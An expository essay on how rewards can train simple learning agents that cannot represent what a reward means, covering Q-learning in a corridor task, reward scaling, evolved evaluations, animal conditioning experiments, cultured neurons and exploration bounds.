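# Using rewards to give goals to simple learning agents that cannot represent what the reward means

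## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent by trial and error. The agent may be a computer program, a robot or an animal. After it acts, it receives a number called a reward, and its behaviour shifts towards whatever brought higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, traces the field to early cybernetics and to work in statistics, psychology and neuroscience. According to the survey, the field is attractive because a designer can program an agent by reward and punishment without specifying how to do the task. The simplest such agents have no language and no model of the world, and some consist of little more than a table of numbers. A designer can give one of these agents a goal only through rewards, and the agent cannot represent what the rewards are for.

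### Why people do not hire ants

An argument about ants illustrates the difficulty. People who discuss advanced AI sometimes suggest that it might trade with humanity rather than destroy it, and others answer that humans do not trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) asks why not. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing a person could not simply take. Grace thinks this is broadly wrong, because ants could mostly offer labour, which nobody can take by force. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, carry adhesive to a crack, check a wall for smoke or work out which direction a scent is coming from. They would also be cheap. Grace guesses that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, and that for about $5 a day they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. These figures are rough guesses, but the gap is wide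 enough that the argument does not depend on their being exact.

Grace argues that people can't trade with ants because nobody can tell the ants what the job is or get them to recognise that payment would follow. Besides the language barrier, Grace suspects a "conceptual poverty", and perhaps too little memory and continuity for an ant to keep an agreement it made five minutes earlier. Still, very little communication would be enough. For example, if people could tell the ants in a house that leaving at once would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

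Ted Sanders, replying to the essay, doubted that communication was the only barrier. Even if the ants understood and accepted an offer of 5 kg of sugar for a clean cafeteria floor, they would still have to plan the cleaning, get the rest of the colony to join in, and judge when the floor was clean enough. They would also have to find the bin, even when a human janitor had moved it.

Apart from motivating a colony, which has no counterpart in a single learner, the exchange involves three things that an agent may fail to represent. The first is the benefit: that sugar is available and depends on doing the job. The second is where the goal is, including how to recognise it on arrival, as with the bin and the clean-enough floor. The third is the steps that lead from where the agent is now to the goal. Psychologists use a similar test. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in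 Animals and Intelligent Machines*, behaviour is goal-directed when a representation of the expected consequences drives it and when it depends on the agent's knowledge that its actions cause the outcome. An agent needs both the representation and the knowledge to act on a promise of sugar.

And yet people do get ants to do things with sugar. Detecting disease by scent is on Grace's list of jobs, and researchers have trained ants for it. *Volatile Organic Compounds in Biological Matrices*, a review, describes an experiment in which ants went through three training rounds in a ring-shaped arena where the odour of ovarian cancer cells went together with a sugar solution. The researchers then watched how the ants examined that odour and another one. In the experiments of *The scent of mixtures*, 1,060 ants met an odour together with sugar six times each, and by the end about 85% of their responses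 were the conditioned ones. Nobody offered these ants anything. The sugar arrived, and the ants changed. (In the six-trial experiment the ants only had to learn that an odour goes with sugar, which is less than learning an action that earns it.)

### Offer, reinforcement and message

The word "reward" covers several practices that work in different ways. A parent who promises a teenager $20 for mowing the lawn is using reward as an offer. The money motivates the teenager before anyone hands it over, so it has to work through the teenager's idea of it. The teenager also has to know which lawn to mow and how to start the mower.

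An owner who gives a dog a treat each time it obeys is using reward as reinforcement. The treats make the dog more likely to obey in future, and *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* notes that this remains true even if the owner later withholds them. Reinforcement does not require the dog to look forward to its treat, though it may well do so, since dogs are not especially simple learners. It requires only a process in the learner that changes its dispositions after the reward arrives.

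In a children's game, one player hides an object and calls out "warmer" or "colder" while the other searches. The searcher treats each word as evidence about where the object is, rather than as something worth collecting. Reward used this way is a message. People who train robots by hand seem to use approval similarly. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports that several researchers treat a trainer's approval as information about the behaviour the trainer has in mind. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) gives evidence that people's feedback depends on what the learner already does.

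The same biscuit can serve in all these ways, depending on what happens in the dog. It is an offer when the owner holds it up before the dog sits, and reinforcement when the owner hands it over afterwards. A dog that worked out from the biscuit what its owner wanted would be reading it as a message.

Offers, reinforcement and messages differ in which representations they need and in what can stand in for the ones the agent lacks. An offer needs the agent to represent the benefit, because otherwise it has no reason to start. If it also can't represent the place or the steps, it may accept the offer and then fail at the job, as Sanders's ants would. Reinforcement seems to need none of these representations in advance, which is why it suits ants and tables of numbers. But an agent that never reaches the reward gets no reinforcement, and one that reaches it after a hundred actions gets a single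 number for all of them. Something else has to bring the agent to the goal and then sort out which actions helped. A message needs either an agent with an idea of a teacher who wants something, or a designer who builds that idea into the way the agent learns.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Kaelbling and colleagues use an imaginary exchange to show how little information the agent gets. The agent is in state 65 with four possible actions. It takes action 2, receives 7 units of reinforcement and is now in state 15. Its next action brings a reinforcement of -4 units and returns it to state 65. It tries action 2 again, this time receiving 5 units and ending up in state 44. Nobody tells the agent what state 65 is, what the units measure, or whether a different action would have been better. Gureckis Lab's teaching material *intro to rl* compares such feedback to a grade in a class,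 from which a student can see how well the work went but not how to answer any particular question.

The agent is whatever chooses the actions and changes its choices with experience. The state is the situation the agent is in, which it may perceive only partly. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, that one image of a door could fit many locations, each of which might need a different action. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action if the agent chooses partly at random. The reward function $R(s,a)$ is the designer's rule for which number follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the probabilities of the next state and of the reward depend only on the present state and action, researchers call the arrangement a Markov decision process.

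An action can pay badly now and well later, so a learner that looked only at the next reward would often go wrong. The quantity that matters is the return, the sum of the rewards from time $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy explains that discounting serves two purposes. It keeps the return finite even if the agent goes on forever, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and rewards are limited in size. It also favours earlier rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. Many tasks are divided into episodes, separate attempts that each start afresh and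 end when the agent reaches a final state.

The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from it, on average, if it follows a given policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ \pi\right]$$

An agent can use state values to choose an action only if it knows which state each action leads to. The usual remedy is to assign values to actions instead. The Q-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ after that. An agent with good Q-values can choose the action with the highest one without knowing where that action leads.

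"Expect" is used here in its mathematical sense. A Q-value of 0.86 measures how much reward tends to follow an action, but it doesn't represent what the reward is, where it comes from or why anyone gives it. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 or a value of 4.3 has no meaning on its own and gets its meaning only from the preference ordering that such numbers express. An agent can therefore have accurate Q-values and still lack every representation that Grace and Sanders found missing in the ants.

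Whether an agent can represent what its reward means depends on how it learns. A model-free learner stores only values or habits. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the value-storing kind as a modern version of Thorndike's law of effect, the principle in psychology that an action which leads to reward becomes more likely. Such a learner keeps its values in a look-up table, so choosing an action takes little computation, but when the world changes it cannot adjust until it has experienced the consequences itself. A model-based learner also learns what its actions lead to and where the rewards are, and it uses that knowledge to plan. It adapts quickly, but searching through possible futures takes a lot of computation.

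Psychologists test whether an animal acts from habit or on a representation of the outcome by making the reward less valuable to it. They train the animal to work for a food and then let it eat that food until it is full. An animal that acts on a representation of the outcome soon stops working for the food, while one that acts from habit keeps working, as *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* explains. Because of such results, many researchers equate habit with model-free learning. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that the match is imperfect, because rewards drive model-free learning throughout, whereas a settled habit no longer depends on its outcome.

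"Goal" can refer to the designer's goal or the agent's. For Abel and Ho, a goal is a representation that combines with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching prevents it. A model-free learner may have no such representation. It has a reward function that somebody else chose and, after enough training, perhaps behaviour that serves that person's goal. Designers who set goals by reward rely on Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) finds that this holds only for goals that meet certain requirements.

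### The corridor

A very small task is enough to show each of these difficulties. The agent moves along a corridor of cells numbered 0 to $N$. It starts each episode in cell 0 and has two actions, left and right, which move it one cell in that direction, except that left does nothing in cell 0. Entering cell $N$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other action gives a reward of 0. Researchers call a reward function like this sparse because it is zero almost everywhere.

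The designer wants the learner to reach the far end of the corridor, preferably quickly, but the learner receives no description of this goal. It is model-free and has only a table with one Q-value for each action in each cell from 0 to $N-1$, which makes $2N$ numbers. It identifies its current cell only by a label. Nothing in the table shows that cell 4 is next to cell 5, so shuffling the labels before training would leave the learner no worse off. The table also has no entry for the reward itself and no record of where the corridor ends. Every Q-value starts at zero, so the table initially doesn't favour right over left.

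## How a reward can work on an agent that does not represent its benefit

The corridor learner begins with a table of zeros, and only rewards can change it. A common procedure for this is Q-learning, which adjusts a single entry after each step. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. The program then makes this change:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

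The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old entry. The reward just received is $r$. The term with "max" is the highest entry for any action in the new state, discounted by one step, and it serves as an estimate of all the reward still to come. This term is zero if the episode has just ended. The sum of $r$ and this term is a new estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$. Subtracting the old entry from this estimate gives the old entry's apparent error. The learning rate $\alpha$ (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the program corrects at once.

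Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the agent starts by wandering. While every reward and every entry is 0, the error is 0 and the table does not change. Eventually the agent steps right from cell $N-1$ into cell $N$. The reward is 1, the old entry is 0 and the episode is over, so the error is 1 and the entry for going right in cell $N-1$ rises to 0.5. This is the only one of the table's $2N$ entries that changes on this step. It rises to 0.75 on the next arrival and to 0.875 on the one after. An agent that picks the action with the highest entry will now step right whenever it is in cell $N-1$, although nothing in the agent represents a goal or a benefit.

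### Useless as an offer, useful on delivery

Grace's ants might suggest that rewards are no use to an agent that cannot grasp what it stands to gain, and this is true of offered rewards. Until the agent in the corridor first reaches the far end, it behaves the same whether the reward there is 1, 1,000 or nothing, because its update rule has no input for a promised reward.

A reward that arrives can train an agent that does not represent its benefit, provided that a working update rule receives it. If the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0, the table stays the same however many rewards arrive. The rule is also the only thing that makes a reward of 1 worth getting. If the programmer replaced "max" with "min" and had the agent choose the action with the lowest entry, the same reward would train it to avoid cell $N$. The procedure the designer wrote therefore determines whether the reward counts as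 good, and the agent does not need to represent that it is.

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* discusses deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network replaces the table. It argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that such agents will not come to value the reward signal itself as their main aim. The second claim is trivially true of a table, which has no entry for the reward signal. But the table's entries estimate future reward, so a fully trained Q-learner behaves just like an agent that wants as much reward as possible. Experience with tables can't settle whether a network large enough to represent its own reward signal would come to want it.

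### What a reward of 7 means

Abel and Ho argue that rewards get their meaning only from the preferences they express. If so, two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order mean the same thing. Abel and Ho draw on a classic result by von Neumann and Morgenstern about utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes according to how much someone prefers them. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the preferences they express. Multiplying rewards by a positive constant also never changes the preferences, but adding a constant to them preserves the preferences only in some tasks.

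If the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number $c$, every return becomes $c$ times as large and the ranking of policies stays the same. A reward of 7 at the end of the corridor therefore specifies the same goal as a reward of 700. Multiplying by zero would remove the goal, and multiplying by a negative number would turn it into something to avoid. In Q-learning that starts from zeros, multiplying by $c$ also leaves the course of training unchanged if the agent looks only at which entry is highest, because each entry is always exactly $c$ times what it would have been. Some agents instead choose at random, with odds that depend on the gaps between entries, and these will experiment more or less than before.

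Suppose the designer adds a constant $b$ to the reward for every step. In a task that never ends, this adds $b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = b/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every policy, so their ranking does not change. In a task that ends after $T$ steps, it adds $b(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. If $b$ is positive, this amount grows with $T$, so the bonus favours policies that take longer to finish.

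In the corridor, an agent that enters cell $N$ on its $T$-th step now has the return

$$G = \gamma^{T-1} + b\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma} = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{T}\left(\frac{1}{\gamma} - \frac{b}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The arrival time appears only in $\gamma^T$, which shrinks as $T$ grows, so the agent does best to arrive as early as possible if the expression in the large brackets is positive, and never to arrive if it is negative. The sign changes at $b = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ is just over 0.0101, or about a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal. With a bonus of 0.02 and a corridor of $N = 10$, walking straight to the end earns about 1.10, while pacing up and down forever earns 2. The threshold does not depend on the length of the corridor. Even an agent in cell $N-1$ would get 1.02 for finishing and 2 for turning back and never finishing.

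A designer might add a small penalty per step to make the agent hurry. In the corridor as it stands, this doesn't change the best policy. But if going left in cell 0 also ended the episode, with no reward, then at $N = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ any penalty above about 0.107 per step would make it best to leave by that exit at once. So the designer's reward of 7 (or 1) specifies a goal only in combination with the other rewards, the discount factor and the rule for when an episode ends.

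In animal experiments, the experimenter chooses how much sugar to put in the water, but the animal's nervous system determines what that sugar is worth. *Bundling and segregation affect pheromone deposition, but not choice, in an ant* (De Agrò, Matschunas and Czaczkes, 2022) reviews evidence that ants value sugar on a roughly logarithmic scale. Ants prefer a steady source of 0.55 molar sucrose to one that varies between 0.1 and 1.0, although the average concentration is the same. They are indifferent between a steady 0.3 and a source that offers either 0.1 or 0.9, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.3. Taking a logarithm does more than multiply and add, so it can change which option comes out best, as in the first comparison.

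According to De Agrò and colleagues, an ant that has learned to expect a very sweet reward is more likely to refuse a moderate one. Their own experiment varied the arrangement of sugar drops at the end of a 75 cm runway. Ants that found two tiny drops just before a large one laid about 80% more pheromone on the way home than ants that found only the large drop, but when ants chose between the odours of the two runways, they did not prefer the one with the extra drops. If pheromone and choice both measure value, the two measures disagree here, and an experimenter using them to infer the size of the reward would reach a different conclusion from each.

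### Evaluation supplied by evolution

Something must have built the ants' way of valuing sugar. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that at least part of any such evaluation system has to be innate. To learn, an agent needs to evaluate whether a change in its behaviour was good. If it had learned how to do that, the earlier learning would have needed an evaluation of its own, and so on without end. The regress stops at the designer's reward function in the corridor, and at whatever natural selection has put in place in animals. Pleasure is not a feature of the environment, so animals have to evolve a tendency to feel it in conditions that help them reproduce.

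Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated this arrangement in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, and Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe the set-up in detail in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. The agents move on a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns the agent's present state into a number for how good that state is, and its connection weights stay fixed from birth. The action network chooses one of four moves, and its weights change during life. At every step the program subtracts the evaluation of the previous state from that of the new state and uses the difference as the reward for the last move. If the evaluation has gone up, the move becomes more likely.

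An agent inherits the weights of its evaluation network and the starting weights of its action network. It dies if its energy runs out or a predator catches it, and it can reproduce once it has stored enough energy. Its offspring inherit its genes with random mutations, sometimes mixed with a neighbour's genes. Nobody scores the agents, but a lineage whose evaluation network gives high numbers to the wrong things learns the wrong behaviour and tends to die out.

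Ackley and Littman compared how long populations lasted before extinction. On average, those with both evolution and learning lasted longest. Populations that only learned lasted nearly as long, while those that only evolved died out much sooner. The small difference between the first two makes it hard to credit evolved evaluation with the success, because evaluation networks could not improve in the runs without evolution. The genes provide better evidence of its role. In early generations, the genes that made nearness to food count as good varied little across the population, while those for the initial action weights varied a lot. Later this reversed. Ackley and Littman's explanation is that early agents needed the evaluation to learn to approach food, whereas their descendants approached food from birth and no longer needed it. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed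 this effect or measured its strength.

The evaluation network also had an easy task because, as Batali and Grundy point out, its inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined which agents died and which reproduced. They removed this help in their own simulations, where an agent perceives only the number of its current state, in binary. Each world has 16 states and four actions. In one world, states whose number contains two 1s add to fitness, those with three or four subtract from it, and the rest have no effect. No input is marked as good or bad. In some of these simulations, evolution still produced evaluations accurate enough to guide learning. The evaluations also contained systematic distortions, some of which improved the agents' behaviour, so the most useful reward may differ from the aim it serves.

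An inherited evaluation is useful even though selection ultimately determines which agents succeed, partly because selection gives a learner very little information. In an interview for the book *Out of Control*, Ackley described looking for the least informative teacher possible and settling on death. An inherited evaluation gives a signal at every step, rather than once per lifetime, in the form that a learning rule can use.

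According to *Out of Control*, Ackley also tried to improve on evolution by editing the genes of well-adapted creatures so that they could use resources they had overlooked. As individuals, the edited creatures did better than any before them, but their populations stayed smaller than those of the naturally evolved creatures. Ackley doubted that the edited populations would last more than 300 generations.

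Researchers have continued to study rewards that evolve. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) combines reinforcement learning agents with a simplified evolutionary process in a simulated world. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) compares building the reward into the agent with the usual approach, in which the reward belongs to the environment. If the reward is built into the agent, the environment's designer does not have to design rewards, but researchers lose their common standard for comparing agents. Mathewson thinks that evolving rewards could work but might take a long time, and that people would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was good. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants an agent to do a particular job, because evolution in these simulations selects for survival.

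### When a rat acts on what an outcome is worth

Unlike the corridor learner, a rat can sometimes represent what it is working for. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review the experiments that show this, beginning with one that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then put one group off the pellets by pairing the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. A comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything, the rats that associated the pellets with illness pressed less than the comparison group.

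No pellets came during the final test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing now led to something nasty. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are bad. A Q-learner, being model-free, would at first have pressed as often as before. After long practice, though, a rat's pressing can become a habit that continues even after the pellets have become bad.

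Balleine and Dickinson then asked how a rat assigns value to the outcome it represents. In experiments from 1991, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and received an injection that made them ill, either immediately afterwards or after a delay. One pairing of sucrose with illness did not by itself reduce the pressing. Rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness. They had evidently linked sucrose with illness, but they had to drink it again to learn that they no longer liked it. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning.

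The result is similar for thirst. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* explains that rats had to learn by experience that sugar-water is especially satisfying when they are thirsty, and without that experience they behaved as if they did not know. The essay contrasts this with an experiment in which rats had seen a stick pop out together with a spray of salt water. When an injection made them need salt, they almost instantly began to jump on the stick and gnaw at it, with no salt water to reward them. Apparently, a rat that needs salt can revise how much it values salt without first trying it in that state.

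Rescorla's experiments in the early 1990s cast doubt on incentive learning even for sugar. Rats could press a lever or pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sucrose solution. After one of these foods was paired with illness a single time, the rats did less of the action that had produced it, although they had no chance to taste it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that their results differed from his because of the apparatus. In their studies, rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, and panel-pushing had always fallen at once, without re-tasting. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last action before the food.

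To test this, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, first for water and then, in a single session, for sucrose. Eight rats had the injection immediately after that session, and eight had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. In a test without rewards the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the two groups did not differ on the first action. In another experiment, all the rats had the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but did not change the second. The researchers conclude that a simple association with the food drives the action nearest to it, while earlier actions depend on how good or bad the rat has found the food.

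One experiment with eight rats per group is weak evidence for a general theory, although an earlier study that made the rats full instead of ill found the same pattern. If the theory is right, even an animal that can represent a benefit often has to receive a reward to learn what the benefit is worth. If someone could promise sugar-water to a thirsty rat, the promise's effect would still depend on the rat having drunk sugar-water while thirsty before.

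### Neurons in a dish

An experimenter cannot reward a culture of neurons with food or write its update rule. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, nevertheless tried to train such cultures to play a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to meet a moving ball. They grew cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip full of electrodes. Each chip held roughly a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the work. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. Activity in some regions moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

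The team based the feedback on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same regular stimulation, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction. If the theory is right, the cells should change their activity in ways that lead to fewer misses.

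Kagan and colleagues analysed 399 sessions, 239 with cultures playing the game and the rest with controls. The controls included chips without cells, a paddle moved by random noise, and cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the game. Only the cultures playing the game averaged more hits before a miss in the 15 minutes after the first 5 than in those first 5, and by the end they outperformed every control. The human cells started out worse than the chips without cells, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a poor start.

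The team varied the feedback in a further 486 sessions. Some cultures received the usual stimulation after hits and misses. Others received silence of the same length, after which the game restarted. For a third group, the ball kept bouncing after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual stimulation improved within a session, which is good evidence that the feedback mattered and that information about the ball was not enough. However, performance did not improve over the three days of testing, so the gains within sessions did not build up.

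The evidence for the theory behind the feedback is weaker. The team measured disorder in the cells' activity as a stand-in for surprise. Activity became more disordered after unpredictable stimulation, as predicted. But it became even more disordered after silence, and the cultures given silence learned less. Kagan and colleagues note that disorder inside the culture need not match the unpredictability of the stimulation, but then the measurement can't show that the cells were avoiding surprise. Bursts of irregular stimulation might instead disrupt the patterns of activity that came before a miss while leaving successful patterns intact. This would also be reinforcement, but it wouldn't require the cells to predict anything.

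The paper's claim of sentience adds little, because the paper counts a system as sentient if it is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The corridor learner arguably meets this definition too, since it responds to the label of its cell and adapts its table.

Neurons had been trained in similar ways before. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, describes earlier cultures that learned to keep a simulated aircraft stable. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, also from 2025, uses the Pong system to compare how much experience the cultures and deep reinforcement learning programs need. A 2026 review, *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, reports that organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of brain tissue, showed goal-directed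 learning when balancing a pole on a moving cart. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, also from 2026, reads Braille patterns out of organoid activity, but it gives the tissue no feedback and says it is not a test of learning.

### Goals the agent cannot perceive being met

The dish received a signal after every hit and every miss. But an agent's goal may concern things it never observes. Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, though she will probably never see the result. Kosoy asks when an agent can learn to pursue a goal like this.

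A reward cannot always work on such an agent. For example, an agent might have two actions and make the same observation whichever it takes. One hypothesis is that the first action always earns a reward of 1 and the second always earns 0, and the other is the reverse. The agent sees neither the reward nor any trace of it, so no amount of experience favours either hypothesis. The designer could have the agent use its best estimate of the reward instead, but if the hypotheses are equally likely, that estimate is one half for both actions. The agent would then seem to have nothing left to learn, yet it would still miss half of the available reward on average.

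Kosoy's remedy is to attach rewards only to differences that could show up in some observation. The essay defines a state by the probabilities of everything the agent might observe from there on, for every way it might act. If two states give identical probabilities, they count as one state and must have the same reward. The reward function $R$ also has to respect mixtures. If a state $\theta$ (theta) behaves exactly like a lottery that gives $\theta_1$ with probability $p$ and $\theta_2$ otherwise, then

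$$R(\theta) = p\,R(\theta_1) + (1-p)\,R(\theta_2)$$

The reward must depend only on things that observations could reveal. Kosoy proves that for every continuous reward function of this kind, there is an experiment that estimates the reward. The agent follows a procedure that is certain to end, then computes a number from its observations. On average, this number equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

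The experiment may damage the agent's work. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent has to make paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look in, but doing so sets the machinery moving and ruins whatever shape the metal was in, so it can look only occasionally. Kosoy analyses a learner that alternates stretches of ordinary work with experiments to measure the reward, and proves a limit on how much it loses compared with an agent that knew its environment from the start. The proof assumes that every mistake can be reversed, so it does not cover, for instance, a bodyguard robot that has to decide whether to block a bullet with its own body.

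A learner of this kind holds hypotheses about the world and plans with them. A table of Q-values can't do that, so the designer has to run the experiment and supply the result as a reward. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which metal a ball is made of but doesn't know which metal is heavier. A designer could train a table learner on this task by weighing every ball and giving a reward of 1 for each one in the right bin. The robot doesn't need to learn that the task is about weight. If weighing is slow, it is enough to weigh a random tenth of the balls, give a reward of 10 for each of those in the right bin, and give 0 for everything else. The average reward for a correct choice is still 1. The individual rewards vary much more, so training takes longer, but if the learning rate falls gradually enough, the table's entries settle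 at the same values.

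## How the agent finds a goal whose location it does not know

The agent has to reach the reward before the reward can train its table of numbers. In the corridor, every entry stays at zero until the agent first reaches cell $N$, so the table cannot guide it on that first trip. If the agent always chose left when two entries were equal, it would stay in cell 0 forever. The usual remedy is to choose at random between equal entries, so the agent begins by wandering.

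### How long wandering takes

Let $d_k$ be the average number of steps that a wandering agent needs to get from cell $k$ to cell $k+1$. In cell 0, each step succeeds half the time, so $d_0 = 2$. In any later cell, a step either succeeds or puts the agent one cell further back, and then it has to return to cell $k$ and try again:

$$d_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{k-1} + d_k\right), \quad\text{so}\quad d_k = d_{k-1} + 2 = 2(k+1)$$

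These add up to $N(N+1)$ steps over cells 0 to $N-1$, which is 110 steps for $N = 10$ and 420 for $N = 20$. Wandering is therefore slow but workable.

Now suppose that going left sends the agent all the way back to cell 0. Let $T_k$ be the average number of steps it takes to reach cell $k$ from the start. To reach cell $k+1$, the agent has to get to cell $k$ and take one more step, and half the time that step sends it back to begin again:

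$$T_{k+1} = T_k + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}T_{k+1}, \quad\text{so}\quad T_{k+1} = 2T_k + 2 \quad\text{and}\quad T_N = 2^{N+1} - 2$$

The average is now 2,046 steps for $N = 10$ and 2,097,150 for $N = 20$. With 40 cells it would be about 2.2 trillion. The reward function and the best policy are the same as before.

Wandering can also fail when each mistake sets the agent back only slightly. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) describes a "quicksand" world in which nearly every state has two actions that lead one step back and only one that leads forward. With 11 states, a random walk takes 4,062 steps on average to reach the goal. Wandering fails here because wrong actions outnumber right ones, which is probably true of most jobs people would want done.

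### Charging for every step

Earlier researchers had concluded from results like these that a learner with no prior knowledge would often need exponentially many steps unless its algorithm was extended. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that a small change to the rewards or to the initial table values is enough to avoid this. Koenig and Simmons developed the analysis in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996). Their agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 1 in a deterministic world, and always picks the action with the highest value in its table. If the table starts at zero and only reaching the goal is rewarded, the number of steps before the agent first reaches the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states $n$. If every action instead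 gives a reward of $-1$ and reaching the goal adds nothing, the worst case grows only in proportion to $n^3$.

The penalty for each step helps because it lowers the entries for actions the agent has tried. Suppose the agent is in the corridor with resets, without discounting, and tries left first whenever it has no preference. In cell 0 it goes left and stays where it is, so the entry for left falls to -1. The entry for right is still 0, so the agent goes right, and that entry falls to -1 too. In cell 1 it goes left and returns to cell 0. The entry for that move falls to -2, because the step adds -1 and the best entry in cell 0 is now -1. When the agent next reaches cell 1, the entry for right is still 0, so it goes right. Untried actions keep an entry of 0, the highest possible when every step is penalized, while the entries for actions that have led nowhere new fall.

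It would not be enough for the agent to count how often it has tried each action. Koenig also analyses an agent that always picks the action it has used least often in its current state, a method that Claude Shannon built into a maze-searching electronic mouse in the late 1940s. In the corridor with resets, this agent alternates between left and right in each cell. If it always starts with left, it has to reach each cell twice before it can move past that cell, and it needs 2,046 steps for $N = 10$, the same as the wanderer's average. Q-learning does better because each entry also reflects the value of the state the action leads to, so the low values of a poor region spread back to the states that lead into it.

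The $n^3$ bound comes from tracking the sum of all the entries in the table minus the highest entry in the agent's current state. This quantity falls by exactly 1 at each step, provided that the agent moves, because the agent uses the highest entry in its state and replaces it with -1 plus the highest entry in the next state. No entry can fall below minus the true number of steps to the goal by that route, and that number is at most $n$. If there are at most $n^2$ entries, the quantity can't fall below $-n^3$, so the agent must reach the goal within $n^3$ steps. For the corridor with resets, the same count, with an allowance for the one action that leaves the agent where it is, guarantees at most 175 steps for $N = 10$ and 650 for $N = 20$.

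Optimistic starting values have the same effect. The designer can keep the reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$, but start every entry in the table at 1, the most that any action could earn. When an action leads to an unexplored place and earns nothing, its entry drops to 0.99, while the entries for untried actions stay at 1. Koenig proves that, until it first reaches the goal, this agent makes the same choices as one that is penalized for each step and doesn't discount, if both break ties in the same way. A designer who can set only the rewards, not the starting values, can therefore penalize steps instead.

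The starting table can also cancel the benefit of the penalty. With a penalty of 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$ and every entry starting at -100, the update gives $-1 + 0.99 \times (-100) = -100$, so the table doesn't change and the agent wanders again. Entries that start too low are even worse, because they make tried actions look better than untried ones. If only reaching the goal gives a reward and the entries start at -1, trying an action raises its entry to -0.99. An agent that happened to go left first in cell 0 would then go left forever.

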